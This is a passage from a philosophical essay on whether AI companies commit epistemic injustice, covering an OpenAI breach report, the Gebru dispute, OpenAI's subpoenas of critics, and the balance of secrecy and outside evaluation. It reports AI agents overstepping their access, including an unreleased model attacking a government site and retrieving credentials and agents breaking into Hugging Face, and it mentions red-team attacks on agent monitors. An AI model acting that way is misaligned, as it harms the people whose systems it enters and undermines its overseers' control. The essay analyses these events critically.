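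In *Epistemic injustice as distributive injustice* (2017), Coady argues that every form of epistemic injustice Fricker describes is distributive, or can usefully be treated that way. A speaker whom prejudiced hearers disbelieve has too small a share of credibility, and a group with little say over shared concepts has too small a share in making them. But this account groups Tom Robinson with Services Australia, even though they were wronged in different ways. The jurors insulted Robinson by refusing to treat him as someone who could tell them the truth. OpenAI didn't send Services Australia a report, but it never doubted that the agency could understand one.

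Coady did not try to work out what a fair share of knowledge would be. Faik Kurtulmuş has done so, starting from John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls thought that a just society fairly distributes "primary goods", such as income and basic liberties, which people need whatever they want from life. Kurtulmuş's *The Epistemic Basic Structure* adds knowledge to these goods, because people need it to choose and revise their plans and to judge laws and policies. Society has to fairly distribute the opportunity to acquire knowledge, so someone who could easily have learned something and didn't bother has no complaint. But people have a real opportunity only if somebody does the research, the results reach them through channels they can use, and they have enough education to understand the results.

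Nobody can know everything, so the theory also has to limit what people have a claim to know. Irzık and Kurtulmuş, in *Distributive Epistemic Justice in Science*, tie claims to knowledge to other claims of justice. If justice already requires public action to protect some interest, such as health, and certain knowledge would help people or their officials protect it, then justice also gives a reason to produce and share that knowledge. Citizens have a claim to know that smoking causes lung cancer but not to know how black holes form. Officials and scientists may know more than other people where their work requires it. Ignorance that results from honest error or from the difficulty of a question is bad luck rather than injustice.

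A claim to knowledge still counts when other considerations outweigh it. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, residents needed to know whether the soil was safe before they moved back. The US Environmental Protection Agency collected about 1,800 samples of soil and sediment, but it concentrated on a few hotspots and left several areas untested. Irzık and Kurtulmuş think that residents who never got an answer would be owed some compensation, even if testing everywhere would have cost too much.

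By this standard, Services Australia had a strong claim to the information from 12 August. A government has to protect the systems that hold its citizens' health information, and the agency could have started repairs four weeks earlier. Until it did, anyone else who found the weakness could presumably have exploited it. The public's claim was weaker before the repair, because announcing an unrepaired weakness invites attacks. It became stronger afterwards, when citizens needed to judge how OpenAI and the government had behaved. The government has published its review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, so the government, rather than OpenAI, is delaying the public's access to part of this information.

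Blame is harder to assign for the period after 10 September. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that many of the messages in it were hoaxes, which makes it a poor channel for news of this kind. OpenAI had better channels, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles, then acting prime minister, that month. But an agency that publishes an address for security reports should expect companies to use it.

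This theory is hard to use to accuse a company. Irzık and Kurtulmuş want to judge the rules and incentives under which institutions produce knowledge, and deliberately avoid telling each researcher what justice requires. AI companies arguably belong among these institutions, since Kurtulmuş includes search engines and think tanks, and AI companies do much of the research on AI safety. But a judgement about the rules would mainly be a criticism of governments that had not required prompt reports. Australia now plans to require them and set up a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

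### Epistemic rights and the case of OxyContin

A theory of rights makes it easier to hold a company responsible, because if someone has a right, someone else has a duty. *With the intent to defraud or mislead* (Watson, 2021) defines epistemic rights as rights concerning goods such as information, knowledge and truth. Anyone who disregards the resulting duties without justification violates the right.

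Watson's example is Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 an affiliate of the company and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug, and a court ordered them to pay $634 million. Purdue had trained its sales staff to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was below one per cent, when it was much higher. It also advertised that a dose lasted twelve hours. But an early study in Puerto Rico had found that about half the patients needed another dose sooner. Patients whose dose wears off early can go into withdrawal and crave the drug. Purdue never published the study, and it ignored complaints from doctors and warnings from its own sales force.

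Doctors and patients knew what addiction and withdrawal were, so Fricker's test gives the same result as in the Medicare case. They lacked facts, and Purdue had given them false information. Watson thinks the company broke its duties to tell the truth about its drug, share what it had found, take other people's evidence seriously, and look for evidence it did not have.

OpenAI's conduct was much less serious. The company reported the breach itself, and nothing suggests that it meant to deceive anyone. It did hold back information that the agency needed, so the accusation depends on whether it had a justification. Wanting to give a complete account is a respectable reason for a short delay, but the account OpenAI sent in September, after four weeks, was still incomplete, and an incomplete warning in August would have been more useful to the agency. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found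 no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

Watson's definition depends heavily on the word "unjustifiably", so it will not settle a dispute with a company that thinks its secrecy is justified. But under the definition the company has to give a reason, which others can then examine, as they can OpenAI's.

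### Is this just ordinary distributive justice?

Critics can object that having too little information is like having too little income or clean water. If a company or government is responsible, they can say, that is distributive injustice and needs no special name, and calling it "epistemic" blurs Fricker's original idea of a wrong done to someone as a knower.

Coady replies that unfair distributions of knowledge cannot be reduced to other distributive injustices, because the good that people lack is knowledge. That is a good reason to study them separately, but it does not show that the victim is wronged as a knower. A thief who takes the only medical textbook from a village clinic has taken an epistemic good, and the villagers may suffer for it, but most people would think it enough to call this theft.

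Irzık and Kurtulmuş concede part of this. They accept that when officials lack the knowledge to pursue justice, nobody is wronged as a knower. They still think the injustice has a distinctly epistemic cause, because other goods cannot always replace knowledge. Money, for instance, would not have helped Services Australia find out which files the model had read. This point is sound, but their concession means that the Medicare breach is probably not an epistemic injustice in Fricker's original sense, even though it is about as clear a case of unfairly withheld information as AI has produced.

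Ordinary citizens have a better case. Kurtulmuş values knowledge because people use it to reason about their own lives. Purdue's patients had to rely on a false figure when deciding whether to take a drug, so the company interfered with their reasoning as well as their health. This comes closer to wronging someone as a knower than a late email to a government department does, though it is still not the insult that Robinson suffered. Users of an AI product could make a similar complaint if its maker hid a danger relevant to whether they should use it.

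The dispute over the name has limited practical importance, because either way the remedy is to produce the missing information or share it. An accuser has less to prove under the distributive version, which does not require a gap in the language or the prejudice that Fricker requires for testimonial injustice. But the accuser has to say how much information would have been fair, and people with different theories of justice will give different answers.

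### Knowledge that nobody produced

The idea of unfair distribution is awkward when there is no knowledge to distribute, as a social media case shows. American school districts are suing Meta, the owner of Facebook, and other companies. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) reports their lawyers' account of a 2020 project by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work and published nothing, saying that negative media coverage had tainted the findings, while its staff privately assured a senior executive that the conclusions were valid. One employee worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes were harmful and kept it to themselves.

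Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In the fuller version of the reply reported by LegalReader, a legal news site, the flaw was that people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better whatever its actual effect on them. The project was a pilot to test whether researchers could avoid this problem, and Stone said they could not.

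Meta had the pilot's results while parents and teachers did not. This is a question of distribution whatever the quality of the results, since a company can publish a flawed pilot and explain the flaws. Nobody, including Meta, has results from the larger study, so there are none to distribute unfairly. But if justice only governed how existing knowledge is shared, a company could avoid any complaint by choosing not to investigate.

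Irzık and Kurtulmuş close this loophole by including the production of knowledge in their theory. Teenagers' mental health is the sort of interest that would support a claim to research. But the claim is on society's institutions as a whole, so a government could meet it by paying universities to do the research.

A field can produce a lot of research without anyone studying the right question. Tobacco companies paid for genuine studies of other possible causes of cancer, which the historian Robert Proctor calls "distraction science", and used them to argue that nobody had proved the link with smoking. This misled the public without requiring any scientist to commit fraud. An AI company's long list of safety publications is therefore poor evidence that it has investigated the hazards its users most need to know about.

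Watson says the company itself has a duty to investigate. Purdue never tested OxyContin at eight-hour intervals, although it had good reason to think that many patients needed it that often, and Watson counts this as a violation alongside the unpublished study. Since no company can investigate everything, the duty must have limits. Purdue's case suggests that it could reasonably apply when a company already has evidence of a specific danger and keeps selling the product with a claim that the evidence contradicts.

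It is less clear that Meta crossed this line. If the lawyers are right, Meta had valid evidence of harm, yet it told Congress it had no way of measuring harm to teenage girls. If Stone is right, the pilot showed nothing either way and Meta had good reason to end it. But that would leave the question open, so his answer is a better defence of ending the pilot than of not designing another study. Meta also says it has spent over a decade researching the issues that matter most.

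An AI company's duty to investigate may be stronger than Meta's, because often nobody else can do the work. University researchers don't need Meta's permission to ask people to give up Facebook for a week, but only OpenAI could have searched the records of an unreleased model. For nearly eight weeks after the Medicare breach, it did not know what those records contained. The search was huge, and OpenAI began it only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Before then it had less reason to suspect that a model might attack a government website to answer a question about skin medicines. But it had given a model without its full set of safeguards access to the live internet, which was a reason to check sooner what the model did there.

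## The case that firms refuse to use their critics' concepts

Investigating a hazard does little good if the investigators refuse to use the concepts that would let them recognise it. Lin Farley's group had the term "sexual harassment" by 1975. Suppose that the following year another woman used the term at the benefits office and explained it clearly, and the official still wrote "personal reasons" on her form. The official would have had all the facts and the right concept, but declined to use the concept. Kristie Dotson's idea of contributory injustice fits cases like this. The corresponding accusation against AI companies is that they decline to use the good concepts their critics already have for what AI systems do to people.

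### How powerful people stay ignorant

Dotson (2012), in *A Cautionary Tale*, objects that Fricker writes as if a society had one stock of concepts that everyone depends on equally. A less powerful group may have another stock that suits its experience better. When hearers rely on the dominant stock and refuse to learn the other, they understand less than they could, and the group cannot add what it knows to common knowledge. Landström (2022), in *On hermeneutical openness and wilful hermeneutical ignorance*, explains that the injustice therefore comes from both the prejudice in the dominant concepts and the hearer's choice to stick to them.

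Gaile Pohlhaus, in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), explains how someone can seem open-minded while refusing to understand. People's social position affects what they notice, and they depend on one another for language and concepts. For example, an office cleaner has to know what the manager cares about, but the manager can get by without knowing what the cleaner cares about. The manager also has more opportunities to spread concepts. Common concepts therefore tend to suit managers, and cleaners are the first to notice where those concepts fail.

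If the cleaners offer a new concept, the manager may check it against what managers notice, find nothing it explains, and conclude that it is useless. But people often see what a concept explains only after learning to use it, which takes practice and correction from those who already can, so the manager has rejected the concept without testing it. Pohlhaus thinks that many people dismissed "date rape" and "white privilege" in this way. They also had a motive, because learning such concepts means giving up some power and perhaps discovering one's unearned advantages. Pohlhaus holds them responsible, since nobody's position forces them to stay ignorant.

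On this view, the jurors who convicted Tom Robinson underrated his honesty and also refused to use ideas from black people's experience that would have helped them understand what he said.

Neither philosopher sets out a checklist, but an accuser who relies on their accounts has to show five things:

1. The concepts exist: a less powerful group already has them and uses them.
2. They are adequate, meaning that they help people understand something real better than the usual concepts do.
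3. The hearer could learn them.
4. The hearer declines to, and keeps using worse ones.
5. As a result, what the speaker had to contribute is lost.

Some critics of AI may not meet the first condition, because they have good jobs at universities or even at the companies themselves. They could still suffer contributory injustice if, as Catala (2024) argues in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, it can be local. If all the leading journals in a field favour one method, they can shut out researchers who use another, even though those researchers suffer no similar disadvantage in court or at the doctor's.

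### Timnit Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known candidate for contributory injustice in AI is Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and several others, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. They called such a model a stochastic parrot because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. They also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers train a model on so much text that nobody can later record what it contains.

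One of the paper's examples fits Dotson's idea closely. Developers had filtered a large collection of web pages by removing every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them about sex. This also removes pages that gay and transgender people write for one another, where some of those words are harmless or are insults that the community has reclaimed. The filter relies on the crude concept of a bad word, although the community has an adequate concept, that of a reclaimed word, which developers could easily learn. A model trained on the remaining pages learns less from the people whose pages the filter removed.

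Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that it fell below the company's standard for publication. He said the team had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, instead of the usual two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked Google to tell her who had objected and exactly what they had said. She proposed to agree a leaving date if Google would not meet this and her other conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, and it ended her employment at once. It also cited an email to colleagues in which she had criticised its record on diversity.

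Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. She and her supporters accused the company of censoring research inconvenient for its business. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said internal reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had caused among staff, but did not say the company had been wrong about the paper.

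The first and third conditions are easy to meet here, since Google employed some of the people who had developed the concepts. Whether the second is met depends on the concept. "Documentation debt" describes a real problem, and outsiders still cannot find out what companies trained their models on. "Stochastic parrot" describes language models less well than it used to, because they now do work that is hard to explain as stringing together likely words. A company could reasonably accept "documentation debt" and reject "stochastic parrot".

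The evidence that Google refused to learn is mixed. Researchers can usually add missing citations, so withdrawing the paper was a drastic remedy for the fault that Dean described. But a company can object to a paper without refusing to use its concepts, and Google had already adopted the model card, an earlier idea from Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues. A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. The system cards that AI companies now publish are based on model cards.

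The public did not lose the paper's contribution either. The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it, and the American Dialect Society later chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Google's own researchers may have lost more, especially after the company also dismissed Mitchell for what it said were breaches of its security rules. The case is therefore better evidence that a company can control what its employees publish than that it refuses to use their concepts. Many of Gebru's supporters also believed that Google treated her worse because she is a black woman. If they were right, she suffered testimonial injustice, regardless of what Google thought of the paper's concepts.

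### "Ethics people" and other people's standards

People can refuse critics' concepts without openly dismissing them. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) analyse their own experience as young AI researchers at Stanford and Cornell, using 16 hours of recorded discussions. When they asked whether computer vision research was helping armies and police to watch people, senior colleagues advised them to build "ethical" versions of the technology. Some also warned them against becoming merely "the ethics person" in their area, because others might then overlook their technical skills. The advice was kind, but it implied that ethical questions were a speciality for a few people and that everyone else could carry on as before.

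An assignment in an introductory data science course shows the same habit more clearly. Students had to predict insurance risk from medical records, and one step required them to delete patients whose data were far from the norm. A discussion question then asked who these patients were and how the model might fail them. This taught students to see the problem of excluded patients, but the next step still used the data without them, and the automatic grader gave students no way to object.

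Raman and colleagues say that critics like themselves suffer testimonial injustice when others dismiss them as naive or insufficiently technical. Contributory injustice fits at least as well where people understood the concern and changed nothing. However, the evidence comes from three people, who left out identifying details to protect others, so readers cannot hear their colleagues' side. The evidence is also about universities, not companies. Companies recruit from these courses and labs, which is a reason to look for the same habit of dismissing critics there, but doesn't prove that it exists.

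Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, affect companies more directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that benchmarks shut out the standards of less powerful groups. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers, so whoever designs it decides what a good answer is. Elite Western institutions designed most of the popular ones. An earlier study by Kraft and others found that several of the 20 question sets it examined gave too much weight to men and to Western places. Better data cost money, so a developer has little reason to buy text from other regions if it won't raise the score.

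Including more groups does not necessarily solve this. Many tests of less widely used languages are translated or adapted from English ones, so they measure whether a model can do in another language what English speakers thought worth testing. According to Branford and Kraft, developers account for differences between communities only where existing measures can express them. A community's own idea of a harmful output or a legitimate use has no effect on the score.

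This argument meets the fourth condition less well than it first appears to. Branford and Kraft say that the harm can arise from many small, defensible decisions, with no explicit wrongdoing. Dotson's later work describes such cases better. *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* summarises it as "epistemological resilience", the tendency of a whole system of knowledge to resist change despite evidence against it. This is a reason to reform the system, but it doesn't show that any particular company refused to listen. An accuser would need a case in which a community offered its own standard to a company and the company rejected it. Even so, Branford and Kraft think that rich companies bear more of the responsibility because they have more power to change the system.

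### Which critics do companies ignore?

Critics of AI companies disagree about whose concepts the companies refuse to use. Some critics worry mainly about present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and false accusations. Others fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Each group can make a good case that companies ignore it.

The first group objects that companies prefer to talk about catastrophe. Kayser-Bril, writing for the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, compares them with the cigarette companies whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of directly fighting the evidence against smoking. AI executives reverse this strategy by emphasising dangers that have not yet occurred, which even the nuclear industry never did. Kayser-Bril doubts that they secretly agreed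 on a plan. He thinks they more likely saw that the story worked, partly because politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias.

"Discrimination" is an adequate concept that any company could use, so this complaint fits the checklist fairly well. Laws can also prolong the neglect. California's SB 53, for example, defines a reportable incident so narrowly that it excludes most cases of bias. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, adds that terms such as "frontier AI" and "AI safety" appear so fast that most people have to take executives' word for what is going on.

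The second group objects that companies use the word "catastrophe" without acting on it. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in developing the most powerful language models. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed it then paused, and takes this as a sign that they had another purpose. But people who had sincerely asked for a pause could equally conclude that companies had borrowed their language and ignored their request. They can also point to OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, a bill that many of them supported. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that worked on the bill, says OpenAI asked California's governor to exempt any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. OpenAI says it did not oppose the bill and only suggested ways to align it with other standards.

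Critics concerned about discrimination and critics concerned about extinction may both be right that companies ignore them, because companies can do so in different ways. A company that leaves discrimination out of its account of AI risk is using a worse set of concepts than it could, which is a plausible case of contributory injustice. The charge is not plausible against a company that talks about extinction and carries on as before, because that company has the concept and either disagrees about what to do or is insincere. Even the accusation about discrimination needs qualifying, since companies do test models for bias and publish some of the results.

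The two groups also do to each other some of what they accuse companies of doing. Kayser-Bril says that executives who warn of extinction rely more on films like *The Terminator* than on facts, and that the idea has succeeded because it is useful to the industry. That doesn't answer the arguments for taking the risk of extinction seriously. People who fear extinction, in turn, can treat bias as a minor matter without learning what those who study it have found. Dotson chose the title *A Cautionary Tale* because someone who exposes one exclusion can easily commit another. Neither group has a company's power over the other, but they can still fail to learn from each other.

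### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas, legal demands for documents, on Calvin, Encode's general counsel. One was for Encode and the other for Calvin personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Calvin's home at dinner time. Encode, which had three full-time staff, had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business and filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against the company.

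In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI's conduct here, reprints all nine document requests. Most mention Musk or companies and people connected with him. One asks for the names of all Encode's funders and the amounts they gave, and another for every document about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin objected to handing over private messages and says Musk has never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another small nonprofit, received similar demands about OpenAI's restructuring. To comply, the group would in practice have had to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee with whom it had discussed the restructuring.

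Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the requests by saying that Encode had quickly taken Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Kwon also called delivery by a sheriff standard procedure. He said lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, told the San Francisco Standard that the aim was to expose conflicts of interest.

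Asking who pays a critic can be reasonable, as the tobacco companies' paid research shows, but it can also be a way to avoid what the critic is saying. Landström draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who thought that hearers wrong a speaker when they explain away a claim as a symptom of something else. Calvin similarly complained that OpenAI found it hard to believe Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk and money better than it does for the demand for everything about SB 53, since other requests already dealt with Musk and money.

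Even if OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics with the subpoenas, doing so would not amount to refusing their concepts. The company understood SB 53 well enough to write to the governor about it, and a company that understands its critics may have more reason to want them quiet. The subpoenas therefore do not meet the fourth condition, and teaching OpenAI its critics' concepts would not have prevented them.

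Dotson has a different concept, testimonial smothering, for speakers who silence themselves because their audience seems unwilling or unable to understand. *'Testimonial Throttling' and Epistemic Injustice* quotes Dotson's three conditions: what the speaker would say is risky, the audience has shown that it cannot understand it properly, and this inability comes, or appears to come, from "pernicious ignorance". In Dotson's original essay, *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, such ignorance is a fault in hearers that stops them from giving speakers what they need to communicate.

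A nonprofit that stops criticising OpenAI for fear of legal bills meets the first condition but not the other two, because it expects the company to understand exactly what it says. Calvin told the San Francisco Standard about the subpoena before the governor signed SB 53. He waited until after the signing to tell the fuller story, including the demand for documents about the bill, because he did not want to distract people from it. Johnston also spoke out, though he thought a less experienced person might have given in. Any silencing is therefore more likely among groups that saw what happened and decided not to get involved, and their silence is hard to measure.

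The experience of the young researchers at Stanford and Cornell is closer to testimonial smothering. They worried that colleagues would think them naive for asking whether anyone should build certain technologies, and they felt that some questions were not allowed. But they kept asking, and found a reading group that took their questions seriously.

### Rejecting a concept for good reasons

A company may understand a critic's concept and still think it a bad one. New concepts can be worse than old ones, as "nonconsensual sex" was when American colleges used it instead of "rape". Pohlhaus's account can make an honest rejection hard to recognise, because any refusal may look like more evidence of ignorance. If only people who accept a concept count as having learned it, anyone who rejects it is ignorant by definition.

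Landström avoids this problem by asking hearers to be open to critics rather than to agree with them. An open hearer treats what a critic says as a possible correction to their own view, but may still defend that view. A company can therefore disagree with all of its critics without committing contributory injustice, as long as it has fairly tried out their concepts.

The company's own opinion of how fair it has been will not settle the matter, and its conduct is better evidence. *Wilful hermeneutical ignorance to the (qualified) rescue of knowledge-first* (2024) argues that wilfully ignorant beliefs count as unjustified only because of factors outside the ignorant person's awareness. If so, an executive could sincerely find nothing wrong with their reasons for rejecting a concept and still be wilfully ignorant.

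A company that has learned a concept should be able to apply it to a new case in a way that the concept's users would recognise. For example, a developer who understands reclaimed words can pick out pages that a list of banned words would wrongly remove. The developer may still use the list because checking each page would cost too much, but critics can dispute the cost figures.

The company should also test a concept before rejecting it. It could score a model by both a community's standard and the usual benchmark, publish the cases where they disagree, and explain which result it trusts. If it rejects the community's standard as too vague, it has to judge its own tests equally strictly. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all.

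Finally, critics should be able to answer the firm's reasons. Dean's complaint that the paper left out relevant research was specific enough for Gebru and the others to answer, which counts in Google's favour. But Google asked them to withdraw the paper or remove their names, so nobody found out whether adding more references would have satisfied it.

Some companies refuse to use a concept even though they understand it. If a company's staff use the concept in their own meetings while its spokespeople call it meaningless, the company has understood its critics and is misleading the public. Outsiders usually need internal documents to distinguish this from honest disagreement, and companies seldom release those unless a court orders them to.

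## The case that secrecy and trust in insiders are justified

AI companies have some good reasons for keeping documents private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Companies can also argue that their staff deserve more trust on questions about a model than people who have never seen the evidence, and that the companies already tell outsiders a good deal. If these arguments are right, much of what looks like epistemic injustice is ordinary discretion and well-placed trust.

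### Why some knowledge should stay private

Philosophers of epistemic injustice do not think that everyone should know everything. Fricker points out that nobody needs to know how many hairs will be on their head at midnight on their next birthday, and that people who tried to learn all such facts would have no attention left for useful ones. Good epistemic practice is therefore "necessarily highly selective", and involves keeping a suitable balance of knowledge and ignorance in others as well as in oneself. Fricker credits the philosopher Cynthia Townley with the point that people who cooperate to gain knowledge often have to keep some of it from others. For example, patients would soon tell a doctor less if the doctor repeated what they said to other people.

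AI companies can defend several kinds of secrecy in this way. Chatbot logs contain intimate details that are nobody else's business. A precise description of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Trade secrets are harder to defend on Fricker's grounds because they mainly protect the company. But a firm that had to publish its methods would have less reason to pay for developing them.

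On Fricker's account, it matters that people know what they need to know and tell others what they should, so she does not favour secrecy in general. A company that relies on the argument has to explain why outsiders do not need a particular piece of information, or why giving it to them would do more harm than good.

Security gives companies a reason to be careful even with evaluators they trust. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of letting outsiders examine a closed model. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or find a way round its safeguards. An evaluator could also expose information by accident, lose a password to an attacker, or keep access after the work has ended. The study rates these risks for six kinds of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting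 its internals and training data. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, published it with Google's support.

Attackers have targeted evaluators. In March 2026, someone stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it regarded both as near misses and spent more on security.

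The ratings by Hurel and colleagues come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, rather than from a count of real thefts. The study recommends making access safer rather than reducing it. For example, it proposes that evaluators see only what their task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. Security is therefore a good reason for a company not to put a model's internals on the internet, but a weaker reason to refuse access to a careful evaluator.

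### Believing people who have seen the evidence

The companies can appeal to Fricker's norm that credibility should match the evidence. Suppose a company's researcher has run hundreds of tests on an unreleased model, and an outside critic has read a two-page summary of them. A journalist who believes the researcher over the critic about what happened in the tests is following the norm. The researcher receives no credibility excess and the critic suffers no testimonial injustice, because the journalist's judgement is based on what each of them saw rather than on prejudice.

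*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) describes an authority as someone in a substantially better position than you to gain knowledge, or some similar good, in a particular field. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. An authority may have expertise, as a virologist does, or may simply be in the right place, like a friend who phones from another part of the world to say that the sun is shining there.

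Staff at AI companies often have both advantages. An outside professor may know more about machine learning than they do, but cannot work out the result of an unpublished test from expertise alone.

How far people should defer is more controversial. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, hold that laypeople should adopt an authority's view and let it replace all their own reasons. Jäger thinks this goes too far. AI companies don't need such a strong theory, because they can ask people to give insiders' reports extra weight while still thinking for themselves. Even someone who normally defers to a doctor should stop when the doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day. According to Jäger, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann suggests that laypeople can always ask whether other authorities disagree, whether a claim contains a logical mistake, and whether it implies something false in another field.

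People also have authority only on the subjects where they have the advantage. An employee who has seen the test results knows more about how a model behaves, but not necessarily about how much risk the public should accept, which Chauncey Starr thought technologists should leave to others. Someone who has seen the evidence may also reason badly from it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating its own research. METR noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its criticisms was that the survey's size and framing made it poor evidence about the overall level of risk. Readers had good reason to believe Anthropic's account of what its staff had answered, but less reason to believe what it inferred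 from the answers.

Secrecy weakens this part of the defence in another way. On one account that Jäger discusses, an authority must be able *and prepared* to help other people find out what they want to know. A company that keeps its evidence to itself still knows more than anyone else, but it is not much use to people who want to understand the risk for themselves, because they can only take its word or ignore it.

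### What firms already tell outsiders

Companies can reply that they do not ask people to take everything on trust, since they publish system cards and some also disclose embarrassing incidents. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A company that cared only about its reputation would be unlikely to volunteer such a list.

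AI companies also let in outside evaluators. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release assessments in 2026 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and METR published summaries of both.

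Confidentiality doesn't necessarily undermine an evaluation either. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, it left out details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. According to Sato, a METR staff member, none of this affected its conclusions.

The 19 cases are good evidence that OpenAI discloses some of its failures, but readers cannot tell from them what share it discloses. The company chooses what to publish, and it can only publish failures it has noticed. It took nearly eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah asked the British minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

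### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is a harder case than the GPT-5 case, because Anthropic gave METR unusual access and then removed much of what METR had learned from it. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for people to supervise, so the public has a strong interest in knowing how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

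METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. It took no payment from Anthropic, but the company gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The data METR saw included scores for unreleased Anthropic models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

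The published part of the argument rests mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

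Readers can check some of this. They can see how much the estimate depends on the method, and they can compare the scores of released models with their own tests. But the newest and most important scores belong to models that nobody outside can test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that argument hard to sustain. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

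Readers can check much less about what will happen next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the coming year, which is perhaps its most alarming finding. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot tell whether METR overlooked one.

METR tried to limit the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers also have some reason to trust METR, because it had criticised Anthropic's February report and because Anthropic broadly agrees with the assessment's conclusions. But neither reason lets readers check METR's work. They still have to defer, although at least they can defer to someone who does not work for the company.

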